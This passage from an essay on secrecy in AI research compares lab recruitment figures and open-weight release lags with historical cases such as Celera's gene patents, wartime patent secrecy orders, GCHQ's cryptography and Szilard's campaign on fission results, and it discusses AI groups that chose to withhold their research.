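His forecast that a developer would keep up also looks right. He suggested Meta, but it later closed its flagship model, and Chinese companies have taken over much of the role. Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight model trailed by four months in early 2026, or six under its stricter rule, both well within his limit of a year.

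Continued releases would support his forecast of reactive openness if these companies are releasing their models in response to closed ones. If they mainly want customers for other services, he would have predicted the releases correctly, but for partly the wrong reason.

He thought it more likely than not that this source of openness would shrink substantially after five years, either because the leaders would get too far ahead for others to copy or because the developers that kept up would decide that open release had become too dangerous. Meta partly retreated from open release sooner than that, possibly for commercial reasons, which neither of his explanations included.

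### Does secrecy cost a lab its researchers?

Researchers' wish to publish could limit how far secrecy spreads. *Contracting Over the Disclosure of Scientific Knowledge*, by Gans, Murray and Stern, describes publication as a bargain between scientists, who value disclosure, and their employer, which wants to protect its advantage. They can settle on a patent, a paper, both, or secrecy. Patents can make a firm more willing to publish because it keeps some control over a disclosed idea. AI labs have little such control, so they give up more by publishing, and their researchers need to be harder to replace to get permission to publish.

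DeepMind is the most discussed recent case. Nolan reported that it went from about 12 arrivals for each departure to about 2 while it was tightening its publication rules. Its share of research and advanced-engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa also fell, from 49% to 18.6%. One former engineer said that people who had joined a research lab were suddenly having to build products for Google.

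But Anthropic had the highest ratio of the labs listed, 22 in 2025, compared with 5.7 for OpenAI and 3 for Meta. Anthropic also withholds its findings about capabilities, so secrecy evidently doesn't stop a lab from hiring and keeping people.

The ratio is the number of people who join a lab divided by the number who leave, and it depends heavily on how fast the lab is growing. Zeki Data estimates that Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year, and DeepMind's by 27%. Suppose two labs start a year with 1,000 people each and both lose 100. To grow by 152%, the first has to hire 1,620 people, for a ratio of about 16. To grow by 27%, the second has to hire 370, for a ratio of under 4. Researchers are equally likely to leave either lab, but the first lab's ratio is more than four times as high.

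A falling ratio can therefore mean that a lab is hiring more slowly, losing more people, or both. It also doesn't show how good the researchers are or why they moved. Zeki Data's figures cover 20,900 people at ten companies but may miss some staff.

The timing is only limited evidence that publication restrictions caused the departures. Google had already restricted publication in early 2023, and DeepMind's ratio was still about 12 in the second quarter of that year. The stricter review became public in April 2025, when Google was also pushing the lab to concentrate on Gemini and rivals were offering large sums for experienced staff. Any of these changes could have caused departures.

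Of the people who left DeepMind in the past year, 25% went to Anthropic, the most popular destination, which isn't known for publishing its best methods. Freedom to publish may have mattered more to the researchers who started their own companies, or to those who never applied to DeepMind and so don't appear among its departures.

Anthropic's high ratio doesn't show that secrecy is harmless to recruitment either. The company was growing quickly and could offer shares that might become very valuable. It also still publishes safety research, which may satisfy many of the people it wants to hire. It might have hired even more easily if it had published everything. A better test would compare researchers at the same lab who had similar job offers but differed in whether they had lost the right to publish.

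Secrecy probably hurts a lab's recruiting less now than it did in 2016, when researchers who disliked Apple's ban on publishing could go to Google or Facebook. A researcher who leaves a frontier lab today to publish has fewer places to go with enough processors for similar work. Each lab that becomes secretive therefore makes it a little easier for other secretive labs to hire and keep researchers, even if none of them is deliberately copying its rivals.

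Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks and the AI search company Perplexity, has been urging academics to publish more open research and not to leave for large technology companies. In June 2026, The Information described his campaign as a reaction to how much less the frontier companies were publishing.

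## Has withholding results slowed a field?

People who want AI labs to publish more usually assume that secrecy slows research. This assumption is hard to test in AI because outsiders can't compare the methods labs withheld with similar ones they published. Economists have made such comparisons in genetics and wartime engineering, where accidents of timing kept some results restricted longer than others.

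### The genes Celera sequenced first

In 1999 an American company, Celera, began sequencing the human genome in competition with the public Human Genome Project. The public project posted its data online within 24 hours for anyone to use. Celera released an incomplete draft in 2001 and then stopped sequencing. By 2003 the public project had also sequenced every gene in that draft, and each gene became free to use once the project had sequenced it.

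Until then, Celera controlled the use of 1,682 genes, about 6% of the total. Academics could look at the data and publish research based on them, but anyone who wanted to sell a product had to negotiate a licence. Drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, although they knew the data would be free by 2003. Celera restricted the use of its results but did not keep them secret, so full secrecy may have a larger effect than this case shows.

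Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared later work on these genes with work on other genes sequenced in 2001.

| | Celera's genes | Other genes sequenced in 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of papers, 2001–2009 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Used in a diagnostic test by 2009 | 3.0% | 5.4% |

The effect is smaller than the raw gap, because the public project had sequenced genes of known medical value first, leaving Celera with less promising ones. When Williams adjusted for this by counting the papers on each gene before 2001, her estimate of the loss fell to between 20% and 30%.

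She also compared Celera's own genes by the year the public project reached them, which was 2002 for 1,047 genes and 2003 for the other 635. Earlier papers on a gene did not predict which year the project would reach it, so the two sets were probably about equally promising. Papers on the 2002 genes increased in 2002, and papers on the 2003 genes increased a year later. After that, both sets attracted similar numbers of new papers, but scientists continued to know less about how the 2003 genes affect disease and other traits. The data are consistent with one extra year of restriction causing a permanent loss of one year of research.

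If AI research works the same way, keeping a method secret for four months delays the work that builds on it by about four months, and researchers don't make up the time afterwards. That would support measuring the effect of secrecy on the pace of research by how long another group takes to find and share the method.

Genetics as a whole probably lost much less than 20% to 30%, because Celera held only a small share of genes and scientists who avoided those could study others. The company may even have sped the field up. The public project had planned to finish in 2005, but moved the date to 2003 after Celera entered the race. Williams estimates the harm from Celera's restrictions given that the company existed, and leaves open whether genetics would have been better off without it.

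### Patents under wartime secrecy

In July 1940 the US Congress allowed the Patent Office to order inventors to keep quiet if disclosure might harm national defence. From 1941, anyone who disobeyed faced up to two years in prison. The office issued about 11,200 of these orders during the Second World War, covering roughly one patent application in 25, including inventions in radar, cryptography and synthetic materials. It lifted nearly all of them on 30 November 1945. An inventor who applied in 1940 might therefore have had to stay silent for five years, and one who applied in 1945 for only a few months.

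*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) used this difference to measure how secrecy affected later inventions. Gross compared secret patents with others from the same year and field of technology. Among inventors without government research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940, which had been secret for longer. The gap came from inventions filed three or four years afterwards and then faded, so Gross thinks the long-secret patents lost a generation of follow-on inventions but were not permanently forgotten.

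Companies cited their own secret patents equally often regardless of how long the secrecy orders lasted. This fits his explanation, since companies already knew about their own work, whether or not the patents had been published.

Gross found no effect on patents held by government research contractors. These contractors could ask for permission to share secret inventions, especially with military suppliers, which may have been enough to keep the work going. If so, a lab that shares a method with a few other groups might avoid much of the slowdown in research that secrecy would otherwise cause.

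American patents listed citations only from February 1947, so citation counts miss the earliest follow-on inventions. The effect was strongest on whether a patent was cited at all, and Gross could not detect an effect among heavily cited patents. Perhaps inventors found the most important ideas by other routes.

The orders seem to have kept the inventions secret. Gross tracked words that first appeared in the titles of secret patents. Until 1945, these words were no more common in other patents and in books than new words from ordinary patents, and then their use jumped. But the government could imprison people for revealing an invention, while an AI lab can only dismiss or sue an employee who reveals a method.

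### A code invented twice

Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, kept its work on public-key cryptography secret for 27 years. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages had to agree on a secret key beforehand. Public-key cryptography removes that step. The receiver publishes one key that anyone can use to encode a message and keeps a different key, which decodes it, private.

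In the best-known version, the public key contains the product of two very large prime numbers, and decoding a message requires knowing the primes. A computer can multiply them in an instant, but nobody has found a practical way for ordinary computers to find the primes from a large enough product.

| Step | At GCHQ | In public |
|---|---|---|
| The general idea | James Ellis, 1970 | Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, 1976 |
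| A method based on large primes | Clifford Cocks, 1973 | Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, 1977 |
| A way to agree on a key over an open line | Malcolm Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 |

GCHQ did not reveal its part in this until 1997. Its silence delayed public work on the idea by at most about six years, and on the two practical methods by at most about four and two years respectively. Ralph Merkle, then a student at Berkeley, had begun working on the problem in 1974, so the idea would probably have emerged at about the same time even without Diffie and Hellman.

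Those delays are much longer than the four months that DeepSeek and Moonshot needed to match o1. GCHQ had not announced or sold anything, so outsiders had no reason to think the problem had a solution. But very few academics worked on cryptography in the early 1970s, which may explain the delays just as well.

### Szilard's request for silence

GCHQ could simply order its mathematicians not to publish. The physicists who studied nuclear fission in 1939 had to persuade one another.

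In January 1939, physicists learned that a neutron, one of the particles in an atomic nucleus, could split a uranium nucleus and release energy. If each split also released enough new neutrons, they could split more nuclei in a chain reaction, which might power a reactor or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933. He wanted scientists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject.

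According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a group in Paris, and warned that he might send a cable asking for secrecy. No cable came for weeks, and in March the Paris group published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

Fermi's and Szilard's groups had just found the same thing. Szilard and Edward Teller persuaded a reluctant Fermi to have the journal hold back the Columbia papers, and on 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan. Researchers would submit papers as usual, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists agreed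 to help, and so did Niels Bohr, although he doubted that the plan would work.

Joliot-Curie refused. He believed in open science, and his team doubted that every laboratory would honour a pact that seemed to come from two refugees with little standing. If someone else published first, the French might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. An American news report had also wrongly claimed that scientists in Washington had announced the French result. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's 1945 account, instead attributes the refusal to one American letter that had gone to a journal before all the Americans had joined the agreement.

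On 22 April the French reported that each fission released between three and four neutrons, enough for a chain reaction. The true figure is about 2.5. The paper led the physicist George Thomson to warn the British government, and German scientists wrote to their education ministry and war office. Germany held a secret meeting on fission a week after the paper appeared, according to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022).

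So within weeks, one group's decision to publish affected the actions of at least two governments. Weart found that only the French and the Columbia physicists were then doing this kind of experiment, which suggests that their silence could have delayed the news. Any delay would probably have been short, because Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer had each thought of a chain reaction within about a week of one another, and other laboratories could have built the equipment. When war broke out in September, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission anyway.

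### The American agreement of 1940

American physicists continued to publish, so Szilard began by withholding his own work. In February 1940 he sent a journal a long paper on how to build a reactor and asked the editors not to print it. He then suggested that Fermi keep quiet about a measurement Fermi had made with Herbert Anderson. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and they had found that graphite, a form of carbon, was suitable. Fermi lost his temper at the suggestion, but he complied when George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, asked him to keep the result quiet.

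In May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could also undergo fission. The element was plutonium, which the United States later used in the Nagasaki bomb. Szilard persuaded Turner to delay publication too. But in June two physicists at Berkeley reported in print that they had created the element neptunium, the first step of the same process. They had not seen its connection with fission.

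Scientists as far away as Britain protested, which helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin get support for a committee. Journal editors sent it their papers on fission. The committee cleared harmless ones, circulated sensitive ones to a few researchers, and promised to publish those eventually with their original dates. Within weeks, American fission research had largely disappeared from the journals, almost eighteen months before the United States entered the war. The discoverers of plutonium sent the *Physical Review* two letters describing their work, and the details stayed out of print until after the war, according to Inference (2021).

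The committee offered authors much the same protection as Weisskopf's plan had. The main change was that German troops were now overrunning France. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier.

Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, told Grace in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* that he thought Szilard's campaign had modest success. He thought it failed to persuade Joliot-Curie but got physicists used to reviewing papers for security. The government later built its own system of secrecy on that practice.

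The silence also helped reveal the American bomb project to the Soviets. In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov helped discover that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron, and no American responded to this important result. Early in 1942 he searched foreign journals and found that the leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project. JF Ptak Science Books quotes a later remark by Igor Golovin, a colleague of the Soviet project's leader, that the lack of any American reaction helped convince the Soviets that the American project existed. Ord instead dates the Soviets' inference to 1940, and doubts that the Americans could realistically have prevented it.

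### Did the silence hold Germany back?

Weart argues that publishing the graphite result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. German scientists measured graphite later in 1940 and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to heavy water, which was rare, and never obtained enough of it. A paper by Fermi could have shown them their mistake.

Other evidence makes this less certain. Ord notes that Soviet scientists published a correct assessment of graphite in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and the countries that needed it seem not to have noticed. A paper by Fermi would surely have attracted more attention, but the German scientists would still have had to trust it over their own experiment.

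| Result | What its discoverers did | What happened elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Number of neutrons released by fission, 1939 | The French published it | Britain and Germany took official action |
| Suitability of graphite, 1940 | The Americans withheld it, but Soviet scientists published theirs | Germany and Britain rejected graphite by mistake |
| Creation of neptunium, 1940 | The Americans published it | Soviet scientists overlooked the paper until 1943 |
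| Idea of a plutonium bomb, May 1940 | The Americans withheld it | Germany had the idea by July 1940, and Britain by early 1941 |

Turner therefore delayed Germany by about two months by withholding his idea about plutonium. The Soviets first learned of the idea from their spies in 1943.

Mark Walker, a historian of the German project, gives the graphite error less weight than Weart does. On his account, the German army knew that purer graphite might work but thought heavy water more practical, and it decided in early 1942 not to attempt a bomb because it did not expect one in time to affect the war. Money was also a large obstacle. The American project cost $1.8 billion and employed about 125,000 people at its peak. With the right figure for graphite, Germany might have built a working reactor sooner but still been years from a weapon.

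The secrecy misled an ally too. British scientists also got graphite wrong, and went on thinking so until the Americans told them.

### AI groups that kept quiet on purpose

Most AI labs that withhold methods do so at least partly for commercial reasons. A few groups have withheld them because, like Szilard, they feared what others would do with the results.

In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced that it would keep new research private unless it had a specific reason to release it. Its director, Nate Soares, worried that ideas for making AI easier to understand and control could also help people build more powerful AI. He also wanted researchers to follow ideas without worrying whether they would be safe to share, and to save the time spent explaining unfinished work to outsiders.

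Two years later MIRI reported limited progress on the research it had kept private, and in 2024 it shifted its attention to policy and public communication. There is no sign that its secrecy slowed AI. MIRI said its ideas had not worked as hoped, and it had not trained large models that others might have copied. Critics worried more about the effect on MIRI itself. Larks, a pseudonymous reviewer of AI safety charities, complained that donors could hardly judge research they weren't allowed to see. Jessica Taylor, a researcher who left MIRI in 2017, later wrote that even before the announcement she had learned almost nothing about some of her colleagues' projects. If MIRI had published the research, it might still have failed, but outsiders could have learned why.

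Connor Leahy, the student who decided in 2019 not to release his copy of GPT-2, later co-founded EleutherAI and Conjecture, a London company that works on AI safety. In 2022 Conjecture adopted non-disclosure by default and sorted its information into secret, private and public. Leahy explained that researchers cannot take back an idea once they publish it, so sharing one should require a deliberate decision. He thought work on making models behave well would almost certainly turn up ways of making them more capable, because unreliable behaviour was one of the main limits on their usefulness.

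EleutherAI continued to release its models. Conjecture's staff defended this by arguing that the danger came mainly from people knowing that large language models were possible and improved predictably with size. Since that was already public, the staff expected releasing the weights to help safety researchers more than it sped up the field. This argument fits the evidence from GPT-3, since rival labs seem to have saved more time by learning that such a model worked than by learning its details.

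Conjecture was never a frontier lab, so it probably had little to withhold that would have changed the pace of the field. Its published research was called weak in an anonymous 2023 critique, which the company disputed. Outsiders could not tell whether its private work was better.

Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, the company said it generally didn't publish capabilities research because it did not want to speed up progress in capabilities. It released Claude that month, explaining that the gap between Claude and what was publicly available had narrowed.

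OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and started the boom that Anthropic might otherwise have started. Anthropic's restraint could therefore have postponed the boom by about seven months at most. If Christiano's and Habryka's guesses about the effect of ChatGPT are roughly right, the delay probably put off artificial general intelligence by a matter of weeks. Anthropic also published a detailed paper in April 2022 on training an assistant with RLHF, along with some of the data, so other labs could learn much of the method while the product stayed private.

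Some people in AI safety questioned how far Anthropic's restraint went after it released Claude 3 in March 2024 and presented it as better than GPT-4. They said the company had given them the impression that it would not push the frontier forward. A company protecting its profits would also choose the same policy on capabilities research, so outsiders can't tell how much of Anthropic's secrecy is for safety.

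### Bostrom's case against openness

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the best-known argument for this kind of restraint in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He thought that sharing research and code would probably speed up AI development, because more people could use each idea. Companies might invest less in research if they couldn't keep the results to themselves, but he expected this effect to be smaller.

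He was more worried about competition in the last stages before very powerful AI. A lab with a long lead can slow down to make its system safe. For example, a lab that is twelve months ahead and needs six months for safety work can do the work and still finish first. If openness cuts its lead to three months, it has to skip half the work or let a less careful rival overtake it.

Bostrom thought it was good for labs to be open about their safety methods and goals. Openness could also make it less likely that a small group would control the technology, and it would let outsiders help solve safety problems.

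The studies of genes and patents support Shlegeris's view that openness speeds up research, at least research that builds directly on the published result. The evidence on competition is weaker. Leading labs have published much less since 2023, yet he still expects competition to force quick releases. Secrecy does little to relieve that pressure if rivals are only a few months behind.

Secrecy also has drawbacks, and his argument holds only if the benefits outweigh them. One drawback is that mistakes last longer. Besiroglu and colleagues could find the error in the Chinchilla paper because DeepMind had published a chart of its results, whereas the British physicists had no American figure to check theirs against. Secrecy also slowed the American bomb project. In 1941 the British sent over a report on their latest findings, but the head of the American committee filed it away without showing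 it to his scientists. One of the British project's physicists discovered this only when he visited. By then the Americans had gone two years without considering the kind of uranium bomb that would work.

Withholding results also harms safety research. Outsiders can't test or improve a safety method that a lab keeps to itself, other labs may release models without it, and several teams may spend months solving the same problem. A lab could try to publish its safety research and withhold the rest, as Anthropic broadly does, but the dispute over RLHF shows how hard it is to separate the two.

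Sharing results within a limited group would reduce these drawbacks. Weisskopf and Breit both planned for sensitive papers to circulate privately, and the military contractors in Gross's study did not suffer the losses that other inventors did. Bostrom's concern would then apply mainly within the group, where competing members would still lose their leads.

### When withholding has worked

Withholding has delayed others most when few groups could have produced the result. In early 1939 only two groups, one in Paris and one in New York, were measuring how many neutrons fission releases, so an agreement between them might have kept the result secret for a while. Many more groups were able to copy GPT-2.

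Those few groups also have to agree, and one refusal defeated Szilard's plan. Breit succeeded a year later partly because he needed only Americans to agree, and one journal editor handled nearly all their important physics papers. He could also promise authors that they would keep the credit for their discoveries. Szilard had also wanted to pay young physicists who gave up publications, since they had not yet made their names. The war provided the remaining incentive to withhold results. AI labs have no common editor, and they compete for customers as well as credit.

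Finally, secrets last longer when outsiders see no sign that there is anything to find. GCHQ gave no such sign, and academics took years to catch up. Ord thinks one of the most important secrets was that an atomic bomb was possible, because governments hesitated to spend huge sums on something that might never work. The bombing of Hiroshima showed that a bomb could work, and the Soviet Union immediately expanded its project. *A tale of openness and secrecy*, in Physics Today, recounts how nine University of Pennsylvania physicists outside the secret project set out that autumn to learn how the bomb worked and publish what they found.

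Even removing information can draw attention to it. The first edition of the Smyth Report included a sentence about reactor poisoning, which can shut a reactor down. The US government had meant to keep this secret, so it cut the sentence from the next edition. Soviet readers compared the two editions line by line and noticed the omission.

Anthropic withheld Claude from the public in 2022, but it had no agreement with OpenAI to do the same, and OpenAI could build a similar product. A frontier lab that sells its best model also can't surprise its competitors, because they can see what the model does.
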